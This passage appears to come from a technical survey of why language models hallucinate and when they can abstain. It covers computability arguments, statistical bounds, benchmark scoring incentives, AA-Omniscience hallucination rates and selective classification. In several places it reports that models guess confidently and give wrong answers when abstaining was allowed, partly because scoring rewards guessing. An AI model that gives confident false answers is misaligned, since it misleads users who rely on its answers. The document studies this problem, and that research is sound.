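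Humans also have less of an advantage over machines than it may appear. Suppose a program takes your prediction of whether it will halt, and then does the opposite. You cannot answer correctly, but a bystander who trusts you never to make a false claim can work out that you will abstain and that the program will halt. The bystander has this advantage because the program does not act on the bystander's prediction. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

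They also accept that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. More speculatively, they suggest that programs that call the system examining them may become plausible as systems become more general. A coding assistant might well have to review software that calls the same assistant. Developers ordinarily have no reason to write software that does the opposite of what its reviewer predicts, though a malicious one could. Abstaining would then be a good response, because a company could refuse to run any program its reviewer had not certified.

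### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used similar reasoning to argue that the human mind is not a machine. Penrose's version, as presented in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), starts with a single procedure that combines all the methods mathematicians know to be sound for showing that a computation never stops. This procedure cannot settle whether a certain computation, built from the procedure itself, ever stops. Mathematicians can nevertheless see that it never stops, because they know that the procedure is sound. Penrose infers that no procedure captures human mathematical understanding.

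The weak point is the claim to know that the procedure is sound. If the procedure contains all of human mathematical reasoning, mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning is sound. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) states this premise explicitly in a simplified version of the argument, where the human subject reasons from "I know I am sound". Critics have long objected that nobody is entitled to this premise, because people make mistakes and hold beliefs that turn out to be inconsistent.

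Panigrahy and Sharan ask people to assume only that A is accurate, and they build this assumption into the definition of trust. If A is inaccurate, the human "proof" can fail. For example, A might answer "halts". The program would then loop forever, and the people who trusted A would be wrong too. The theorem leaves open whether a human mind is a machine, because it compares one system with people who assume that system is accurate.

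### Allowing the system to be uncertain

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement of certainty by considering a system that answers with probabilities. They call it calibrated if, whenever it has some chance of answering "halts", that chance is within 25 percentage points of the program's actual chance of halting. The program may now use randomness too, and the condition must hold for every program.

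The new program runs A on itself many times and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. If A appears to answer "halts" more often, the program loops forever, and if A appears to answer it less often, the program stops. The comparison is wrong at most 1% of the time, unless the two frequencies are exactly equal, in which case it will probably never finish.

| A's chance of answering "halts" | Program's chance of halting | Within 25 points? |
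|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | At most 1% | No |
| Exactly 50% | At most 10% | No |
| Above 0% but below 50% | At least 99% | No |
| 0% | At least 99% | Condition does not apply |

A calibrated system can therefore never answer "halts", although the program halts with at least 99% probability. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain. Strictly, their definition also lets the system answer "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time, because the same 25-point margin applies to that answer.

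This requirement is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which concerns averages over many predictions. One badly misjudged day barely affects a weather forecaster's record, and a system could likewise misjudge the program in this proof and still be well calibrated over all the programs people ask it about.

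## How often would the unavoidable failures occur?

A system can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never fail in use. Suppose all possible questions are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and users ask question 0 half of the time and question 1 a quarter of the time, with the probability continuing to halve at each step. A system that answers questions 0 to 19 correctly and every later one incorrectly fails on infinitely many questions. But users ask those later questions with a total probability of only 1/2²⁰, so they see about one wrong answer in a million.

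For any fixed probability distribution over questions, some finite list accounts for all but a millionth of what people ask. A proof that a system errs on infinitely many questions therefore puts no lower limit on its error rate.

### A theorem about probability

Suzuki and colleagues build on this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per question, but Suzuki and colleagues allow a set of acceptable outputs, so "Fish" and "A shark is a fish" can both be right. A model hallucinates on a question if its output is outside the set. The set cannot be empty, even for a question that has no yes-or-no answer. For example, if someone asks whether the continuum hypothesis is true, an acceptable reply is that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

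The **hallucination probability** of a model is the probability that it hallucinates on a question drawn at random from a given distribution. If "I don't know" is always acceptable, this is the joint error rate. Otherwise, abstentions count as errors too.

Suzuki and colleagues first strengthen the pessimistic result. Xu and colleagues needed a separate ground truth for each computable model because no program can list all such models. Suzuki and colleagues allow the ground truth to be uncomputable, so their proof can use a list that exists even though no program could produce it. They show that a single ground truth can make every computable model hallucinate on infinitely many questions.

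Their positive theorem holds even for that ground truth. It assumes that the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable:

There is a training procedure that, for every distribution of questions and every ε > 0, brings the hallucination probability below ε after some number of examples, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of examples. That number can depend on the distribution and on ε, but not on the ground truth.

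### Proof by memorization

The training procedure in the proof stores the training pairs in a table. The resulting model looks up each question and returns the stored answer, or an empty string if it finds none. With enough data, the table contains nearly everything people are likely to ask.

The proof counts the empty string as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. But an empty reply is close to an abstention, and a programmer could replace it with "I don't know". The model would then never hallucinate, however little data it had, because every answer in its table is acceptable. Its answer rate would be the probability that a question it receives had already appeared in training. So if abstentions do not count as errors, the theorem is about the answer rate, which approaches 100% as the data grow.

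The amount of data required depends on how long the questions are. Let |Σ| be the number of symbols in the alphabet, and suppose that at most a share q of questions are longer than n characters. According to the proof, the hallucination probability is below 2q, with probability at least 1 − 2q, once the number of examples exceeds

> m = (|Σ|ⁿ⁺¹ / q) × ln(|Σ|ⁿ⁺¹ / 2q).

The statement of the result uses |Σ*|, the number of all finite strings, instead of |Σ|. This must be a misprint, since |Σ*| is infinite and the proof uses |Σ|.

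With a two-letter alphabet and 99% of questions at most 10 letters long, there are only 2,047 short questions to memorize, but the formula requires about 2.4 million examples to bring the hallucination probability below 2%. With 26 letters and a space, and a cutoff of 20 characters, the length of "capital of australia", it requires about 8 × 10³³ examples.

Even a better procedure would need a huge amount of data unless it assumed something about the ground truth. Suppose users ask each of N questions equally often, and the training data contain at most half of them. If the answers follow no pattern, the known answers don't help predict the others, so a model that must always answer will on average get at least half of the questions wrong. A model that may abstain can avoid those errors only by not answering the unseen questions.

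A bound this large is no use to a developer. Suzuki and colleagues say that practical models need less data, and that a proof with realistic numbers would have to use regularities in language. But the bound still refutes the claim that computability theory makes frequent hallucination unavoidable, because the diagonal proof applies to the memorizing model, and that model's hallucination probability can be made arbitrarily low. If a real model hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, including limits on computing time.

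They concede that whether rare errors are acceptable depends on the application. They cite data compression as a precedent, where Shannon's source coding theorem shows that a scheme can ignore most possible messages because those messages hardly ever occur.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the result for cases where new questions resemble the training data, but objects that the world is open-ended, so the future need not resemble the past. (He also criticizes the diagonal proof, whose lead author is a different Xu.) Bowen Xu agrees that "I don't know" should not simply count as wrong, but he does not want a machine that says it about everything outside its records. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, and the memorizing model cannot.

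This is a fair criticism of memorization, but Bowen Xu also concludes that errors of generalization are inevitable. His argument, like the side note on refusal by Xu and colleagues, shows only that finite experience cannot guarantee a correct generalization. A system can abstain when it has little evidence for one.

### Never wrong, and almost never silent

Computability theory has its own account of algorithms that are never wrong but sometimes give no answer. Jockusch and Schupp (2016), in *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability*, compare two kinds of imperfect algorithm for yes-or-no questions:

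- A **generic** algorithm is never wrong, but it may run forever on some inputs, as long as their share of all inputs up to a given size tends to zero as the size grows.
- A **coarse** algorithm answers every input, but it may be wrong on a share that tends to zero.

Some undecidable problems have very simple generic algorithms. In the Post correspondence problem, the input is a collection of dominoes, each with one word on the top and another on the bottom. The question is whether we can lay copies of them in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. In any such row, one word on the first domino must be the beginning of the other. The algorithm answers "no" if no domino has this property, and otherwise gives no answer. With a two-letter alphabet and at most 20 dominoes, whose words have at most 20 letters, it fails to answer fewer than one input in a thousand. Most random inputs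 are easy because one long random word is rarely the beginning of another.

An artificial example shows that a high answer rate can mean little. Take any undecidable set A of whole numbers, and let C contain 2ⁿ for each n in A. Suppose an algorithm for deciding whether a number is in C abstains if the number is a power of 2 and answers "no" otherwise. It answers 999,980 of the first million questions, all correctly, but its answers give no information about A.

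Another encoding of the same undecidable set has no generic algorithm. Every odd number stands for the question of whether 0 is in A, every number divisible by 2 but not by 4 stands for the question about 1, and so on. Each question takes up a fixed share of all numbers (a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on), so a generic algorithm would have to answer at least one number in each group. It would then decide A, which is impossible.

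Sometimes a system can answer far more questions if it is allowed a few errors. Some sets of numbers are so sparse that their share of the numbers up to n tends to zero as n grows, yet no program can list infinitely many numbers outside them. If the question is whether a given number belongs to such a set, an algorithm that always answers "no" is wrong on a share of questions that tends to zero. An algorithm that must never be wrong can answer "no" for only finitely many numbers and "yes" only for members of the set, so the share of questions it answers tends to zero.

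Conversely, Jockusch and Schupp prove in *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density* (2010) that some sets have a generic algorithm but no coarse one. For such a set, no program that outputs "yes", "no" or "I don't know" can always halt, never be wrong, and almost never say "I don't know". Changing every "I don't know" to "no" would turn such a program into a coarse algorithm. So an algorithm that sometimes runs forever cannot always be changed to say "I don't know" instead.

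### Programs that fall off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, find a generic algorithm for the halting problem itself. Their machine has n states and a head that reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape with a left edge and no right end. For each state and symbol, the program specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off the tape, and the computation ends but does not count as halting.

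The algorithm runs the program until one of three things happens, which takes at most n steps:

- The program halts, and the algorithm answers "yes".
- The head falls off the tape, and the algorithm answers "no".
- The program enters a state for the second time, and the algorithm gives up, because the tape may have changed and the program need not be in a loop.

In *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, Gilman and colleagues (2007) have the algorithm loop forever in the third case to keep their definitions simple, but they remark that answering "Don't know" would be more informative.

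As n grows, the share of programs on which the algorithm gives up tends to zero. A random program with many states will probably enter a new state at each of its early steps. Each new state is equally likely to send the head left or right, so the head moves like a random walk. Half of all programs fall off the tape at the first step. About 8% of random walks are still on the tape after 100 steps, but by a theorem of Pólya, the walk eventually falls off with probability one.

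Almost every correct answer is therefore "no, it fell off the tape". *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) calls such cases "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that the theorem holds for reasons unrelated to what interests us. Valmari imagines a language called SpaciousC++, in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if its first half consists of spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. A tester could answer "yes" whenever the spaces are missing and "I don't know" whenever they are present. It would never be wrong and would almost never answer "I don't know", but would be useless to a C++ programmer.

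The argument of Hamkins and Miasnikov also fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, since the head then has no edge to fall off. For that model they prove only that an algorithm can safely answer "no" for about 13.5% of programs (1/e²), namely those with no instruction that leads to the halting state. Whether the share can approach 100% was still open in 2015.

### What holds for every efficient programming language

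*Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) restricts which programming languages count, so that its results depend less on such details. Its programs are strings of bits that take no input. A language is **optimal** if, compared with any other language, its shortest program for a given output is longer by at most a constant number of bits. SpaciousC++ is not optimal, because the spaces double a program's length.

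Now take any algorithm for the halting problem and consider the share of programs of length at most n on which it fails, whether through a wrong answer or through silence. Bienvenu and colleagues prove three results for every optimal language:

- For each algorithm, the failure share eventually stays above some positive number, which can differ from one algorithm to another.
- There is a single positive number ε such that every algorithm's failure share comes close to ε, or exceeds it, at infinitely many lengths.
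- For any target above zero, however small, some algorithm brings the failure share down to about that target at infinitely many lengths.

The algorithms in the third result may give wrong answers. Algorithms that never give wrong answers can do equally well for some languages but not for others, even when we compare only optimal algorithms.

For some program lengths, an algorithm can correctly say whether nearly all programs halt and abstain on the rest, if the language is "left-total". This means that among programs of the same length, those that halt come first in alphabetical order. Suppose that between 60% and 61% of the programs of some length halt. An algorithm can answer "yes" for the first 60% and "no" for the last 39%, and abstain on the 1% in between. The proof shows that suitable percentages exist for infinitely many lengths, but gives no way to calculate them.

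If the language is **effectively optimal**, no never-wrong algorithm can push its failure share below a certain positive number. In such a language, a program that always halts can translate any program from any other language into one that behaves the same way and is longer by at most a constant. The halting problem therefore contains a translated copy of a sparse set like the one described earlier, on which a never-wrong algorithm can almost never answer. This copy makes up at least a fixed positive share of all programs.

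This number can be too small to matter. Take an effectively optimal language and add the rule that a program runs normally only if it begins with 20 zeros, and otherwise halts at once. Programs become 20 bits longer, so the new language is still effectively optimal. But a tester can now answer "yes" to every program without the zeros, which leaves about one program in a million unanswered.

Valmari proves a comparable result for a more familiar language, C++ without comments. If a tester that is never wrong receives a program and its input, the share of cases it leaves unanswered does not tend to zero. The proof gives a lower limit of 256⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾, where s is the size in bytes of a program that contains the tester. For a program of 1,000 bytes, this is about 10⁻²⁴¹¹. The true share may be far larger, but the theorem does not show that a programmer would ever encounter such a case.

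### Who chooses the questions?

Average-case complexity is the study of how efficiently algorithms can solve typical inputs. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) define a problem as a set of yes-or-no questions together with a probability distribution over inputs of each size. An **errorless heuristic** with failure probability δ always outputs the correct answer or a failure symbol, and outputs the symbol with probability at most δ. Its joint error rate is zero, and its answer rate is at least 1 − δ. An ordinary heuristic answers every input and is wrong with probability at most δ. Any errorless heuristic becomes an ordinary one if it guesses instead of outputting the failure symbol.

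The failure symbol often means only that time ran out. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that a problem has errorless heuristics for every δ, with running time polynomial in n/δ, exactly when it has an always-correct algorithm that is fast on average in a suitable sense. The algorithm becomes an errorless heuristic if we stop it after a time limit and output the failure symbol when it has not finished.

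An average-case guarantee loses its advantage over a worst-case guarantee if it must hold for every distribution, because some distributions put nearly all their weight on the hardest inputs. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If every NP problem were easy on average under every distribution, then every NP problem would also be easy in the worst case, and P would equal NP.

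Researchers therefore usually consider only distributions that an efficient program could generate. No one knows whether a problem that is easy on average under all of these distributions must also be easy in the worst case. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that includes NP. The best result so far gives worst-case algorithms that take time 2^O(n/log n), which is far from polynomial.

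A contributor to the online discussion *Can noise have power?* explains that researchers in the field use worst-case analysis because they do not assume they know which inputs the environment will supply. They need not believe that someone is trying to defeat the system. This uncertainty justifies caution about a system with unknown users. But when a developer has a representative sample of users' questions, a worst-case theorem leaves out the most relevant evidence about how often the system will fail.

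The results in this section make very different assumptions about where questions come from. Suzuki and colleagues assume that the training questions and the new ones come from the same fixed distribution. The halting results assume that every program of a given size is equally likely, which is far from true of the programs people write. The diagonal proof doesn't use a distribution of questions.

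Ordinary users will almost never ask a model to predict the output of a program written to contradict it, but a hostile user can ask this every time. A deterministic model that must answer will then always be wrong. If it abstains on these questions, only the hostile user goes without an answer.

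## Why do models that could abstain still guess?

Models often guess at ordinary facts even when they could answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Computability theory doesn't explain this behavior, since a birthday is an ordinary fact and the model was allowed to abstain. Kalai and colleagues look for the causes in how developers train and test models.

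### Generating answers and judging them

In 2023, Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on errors for models whose probabilities match their training text. Their proof covered only statements of fact, with no questions and no option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues add questions and the option to abstain, and derive the bound from a more general link between generating answers and judging them.

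Is-It-Valid is a hypothetical test in which each item is a question with a response. Half of the items come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half pair a question with a randomly chosen response that is plausible but false. The task is to label each item as valid or as an error.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every response. For birthdays, each question has 364 false dates, so we count a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and as an error otherwise. In general, the threshold is 1 divided by the smallest number of false responses to any question. Theorem 1 then states:

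> err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V| / min|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that the model's response to a question is false.
- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model's probabilities misclassify.
- **max|V| / min|E|** is the largest number of valid responses to any question, divided by the smallest number of false ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.
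- **δ** measures how far the model departs from its training text. It is the difference between the share of the model's own responses that are above the threshold and the share of responses in the training text that are.

To illustrate the proof, suppose that a tenth of the false responses pass as valid and a fifth of the training text is rejected as invalid. Half of the test items are false responses and half are training text, so the error rate, err_iiv, is the average of these two shares, 15%, and 2 · err_iiv is their sum, 30%.

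Every false response that passes has a probability above 1/364, so if a tenth of them pass, the model must generate those at least a tenth of the time. If a fifth of the training text is below the threshold, a fifth of the model's responses must be too, give or take δ. Each question has only two valid responses, so valid responses below the threshold can make up at most 2/364 of the total, and the rest of that fifth must be false. The model's error rate is therefore at least 30%, minus δ and 2/364.

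Some items are hard to judge because the model is too simple. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the word that decides this is too far back. If both endings are equally common and it must choose one, it will be wrong half the time.

In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid such errors, but it still cannot work out a stranger's birthday.

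### Facts that appear only once

For such facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training text sometimes gives this answer and sometimes says "I don't know". A question is a **singleton** if the text gives its answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

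> err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ.

If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, we should therefore expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. With a billion examples, the exact bound is 18.9% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the term that depends on N exceeds 90 percentage points, so the bound is below zero and uninformative.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training text leaves out, an idea that came from Alan Turing. If one example is removed at random from the text, the chance that it contained a birthday found nowhere else is exactly the singleton rate. A new example from the same source therefore has about the same chance of giving a birthday that is missing from the text.

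So the errors are mostly about people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. The model may have memorized the birthdays that appear once. The 20% is a share of examples, not of people. If 1,000 examples consist of 200 mentions of people who appear once and 800 mentions of 50 celebrities, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 80% of the people appear only once.

The bound is nearly the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient training method with δ = 0 and an error rate of at most about 20% in this example. But the assumption that facts are random is strong. It suits birthdays better than, for example, native languages, which a model can often infer from a person's name or birthplace.

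### Why abstentions in the training text do not help

The theorem allows the training text to contain any number of abstentions, but a model that imitates the text won't learn from them to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, and the writer of an obituary knows the birthday even if the model has never seen it. The model will therefore give definite dates as often as the text does, including for people it has no information about.

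Suppose that in every 1,000 exchanges like those in the training text, 300 responses are "I don't know", 500 give birthdays the model has learned, and 200 give birthdays it has never seen. The table compares the text with three models.

| | "I don't know" | Right date | Wrong date | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 300 | 700 | 0 | |
| Model that matches the text | 300 | about 500 | about 200 | 0 |
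| Model that abstains when it has not seen the date | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Model that always abstains | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The model in the second row spreads its guesses over 365 dates, so each guess is below the threshold, as are the 200 unseen dates in the text. The model in the third row never gives a response below the threshold, but 20% of the responses in the text are below it. The model's δ is therefore 0.2, and the lower bound on its error rate falls from about 20% to about zero.

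So a model can escape the bound by abstaining when it lacks information, but its responses then no longer match the distribution of its training text. Moving the 300 abstentions from familiar people to unfamiliar ones would make δ nonzero, because dates for familiar people and abstentions are both above the threshold.

Pretraining works against this escape. It minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model assigns to the training text. Suppose we multiply the probability of every response above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the loss at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would reduce the loss, so a flexible model that has finished training should have a δ close to zero. A model that assigns the same probability to every response also has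 δ = 0, so a model can reach zero without having learned anything.

Later training can use a different objective. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its responses. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the later version's did not. The bound therefore doesn't explain why finished chatbots still guess.

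### Learning to recognize a false statement

Later training could teach a model to abstain if a person or program could identify its false statements. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program trained only on true statements could learn to detect hallucinations.

The setup starts with a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements. An adversary picks one as the actual world and reveals its true statements one at a time. The order is arbitrary and repeats are allowed, but every true statement must eventually appear. The detector can check whether a statement is true in any world on the list and whether the model would generate it, but it doesn't know which world is the actual one. After each new statement, it declares whether the model ever generates anything false. It succeeds if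 all its verdicts are correct from some point on.

Their first theorem states that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same evidence, meaning that the learner eventually settles on that world and never switches to another. Computer scientists call this identification in the limit. E. Mark Gold began studying it in 1967, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is possible only for collections of worlds that meet a restrictive condition.

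A simple collection of possible worlds shows how a detector can fail. Let the statements be the positive whole numbers. In world 1 only 1 is true, in world 2 only 1 and 2 are true, and so on, and in one further world every number is true. Suppose a model generates every number. The adversary first reveals 1 repeatedly. Since world 1 might be the actual one, the detector must eventually declare that the model hallucinates. The adversary then reveals 2 repeatedly until the detector declares this again, and continues in the same way with 3, 4 and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the actual world is the one in which every number is true. The detector therefore declares infinitely often that the model hallucinates, although the model never does.

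Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which world i consists of the multiples of i, and mistakenly say that no detector exists for it. The smallest number revealed so far will eventually be i, so a learner can identify the world, and their own theorem then implies that a detector exists. The error does not affect the theorem.

The proof turns each kind of program into the other. A detector can use a learner to find the actual world and then check more and more of the model's statements against it. In the other direction, a learner can use a detector to test each world on the list as if that world were a model. The learner discards any world that lacks a statement the adversary has revealed, and any world that the detector flags as containing falsehoods. Eventually, the first world left on the list is the actual one.

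Detection becomes possible for every list of worlds if the adversary must go through all statements, including false ones, and label each as true or false. The detector then only has to check whether the model generates any statement labeled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear with its label.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The support is limited because the theorem assumes that someone eventually labels every statement, and the paper doesn't establish how many labeled errors a detector would need. Nobody can tell when the detector's verdicts have become final. The detector also classifies the model as a whole, whereas a system deciding whether to abstain needs a verdict on each answer.

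A finite set of labels also has limits. A program that learns to solve Is-It-Valid receives labeled errors too, but no number of labels on other people's birthdays can teach it a stranger's birthday. Labels help if true and false statements differ in a way that a program can learn, and that difference may be in the model's internal states. Karbasi and colleagues cite a classifier by Azaria and Mitchell that reads these states. It learned from sentences labeled true or false and clearly outperformed methods based on the model's output probabilities.

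### What the scoring rewards

Even a model that can estimate its own uncertainty will guess if its training rewards guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero.

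Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, whose graders score responses from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests are training them to guess. Web search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still improves a model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

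Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. Guessing then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero exactly when

> p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

The table applies four penalties to the earlier example of 1,000 questions. In that example, the cautious policy gave 570 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 400 abstentions, while forced answering gave 670 right answers and 330 wrong ones.

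| Penalty L | Threshold t | Cautious policy | Forced answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 570 | 670 |
| 1 | 50% | 540 | 340 |
| 3 | 75% | 480 | −320 |
| 9 | 90% | 300 | −2,300 |

Forced answering scores higher than abstention only when the penalty for an error is less than one third of a point. At one third, the two policies break even.

India's JEE, an engineering entrance exam, and older versions of the American SAT deducted points for wrong answers, and some hallucination tests already do the same. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in each question's instructions, which is known as open-rubric scoring. They also propose that the tests developers already compete on adopt this scoring, not just specialized hallucination tests.

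If testers don't tell models the penalty for a wrong answer, a model that answers often does best when the penalty is small, and one that abstains often does best when it is large. No model can then be best at every penalty unless it is always right. If testers state the penalty, a single model can adjust how often it answers, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different penalties, without asking the model to state a probability.

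Their SimpleQA experiment was a test of this kind, with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The code, described in *Reproducing the experiments*, grades the answers with SimpleQA's standard grading prompt. All four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

A negative score means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, or more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. A model that judged its own confidence accurately and answered only above the threshold would have stayed below these limits. All four therefore either answered when they were less confident than the instructions required, or were too confident, even though the prompt stated the penalty. The results fit the theory that models have learned to guess from their training, but they don't show that benchmark scoring is the cause.

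### How often current models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), that does penalize wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

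The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

> wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It differs from the joint and selective error rates because its denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. The cautious policy in the table above has a rate of 30/430, or 7%. Forced answering has a rate of 100%, and so would any system that always gives a definite answer, even if it were wrong only once in a million questions.

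Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). A few weeks earlier, it had measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

The published net scores for two of these models (48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon) let us estimate their shares of right and wrong answers. The last column leaves out partial answers.

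| Model | "Hallucination rate" | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives more right answers, so it would score higher if errors carried no penalty. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 6 points, and with a penalty of 3 it would lead by about 45 to 13. With a penalty of 9, Claude Opus 5.5 would score about −91, far below a system that always abstains. These calculations assume the answers stay the same, but a model told about the higher penalty might answer fewer questions.

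A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. But a model can also guess less without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that month that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no drop in right answers. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not directly comparable, because the October revision of the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy.

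Net scores have risen quickly. Frontier models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, the best score was 54, on a harder set of questions.

Incentives have also changed a little. The firm combines nine benchmarks into an overall index that developers compete on. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the latest version, and avoiding hallucination another 5%. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and abstains on the rest. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, the model earns 6 points for accuracy and 4.5 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 10.5. If it guessed on every remaining question and got a quarter of them right, its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its total would fall to 6.9 because it would earn no points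 for avoiding hallucination.

### Questions that nobody could answer

The questions in AA-Omniscience have known answers. Other tests, such as AbstentionBench (2025), include questions about the future, questions with false premises and questions that leave out necessary information. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes large evaluations of this kind as finding that even frontier models do not abstain reliably, and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixes the problem.

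Nguyen and colleagues then study ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. Just before a model produces its first word, they compare the highest score it gives any word that would begin an answer with the highest score it gives any word that would begin an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the difference between the two scores correctly predicts whether the model will answer or abstain.

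On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. But if we pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, the models' preference for answering is stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time. The models therefore have information about which questions they cannot answer, but often fail to use it.

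The researchers trace the decision to answer or abstain to a small group of components, typically about 5% of those in a model. Components in earlier layers make an answer more likely. Components in later layers make it less likely, but their effect is often too weak to change the result.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge, which is only partly right. The preference ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round, so no threshold could completely separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The individual components contain more information than their sum. A small program that reads them, trained on questions labeled as answerable or unanswerable, decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. It also cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so it did not improve merely by refusing more.

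## How can abstention be turned into a guarantee on the error rate?

The program that Nguyen and colleagues trained made models better at deciding when to abstain, but it set no limit on how often they would still be wrong. To get such a limit, a developer can leave the model unchanged, add a rule for which answers reach the user, and use a calibration set to determine how strict the rule has to be.

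### A confidence score and a threshold

Engineers call the freedom to decline a question the reject option. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best way to use it when a machine is given the true probability that its best guess is right. The machine should answer if that probability is above a threshold and otherwise reject the question. No other rule with the same answer rate makes fewer errors. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection, just as a penalty of 3 points made 75% the break-even point for guessing in a test.

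For real models, these probabilities are unknown, and the costs can be hard to state, as with an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. Geifman and El-Yaniv give this example in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They let the user set a limit on the error rate instead, and they replace the true probability with a confidence score, which can be any number that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Only the ranking matters, so a score of 99% that should be 70% does no harm if the answers are still in the right order.

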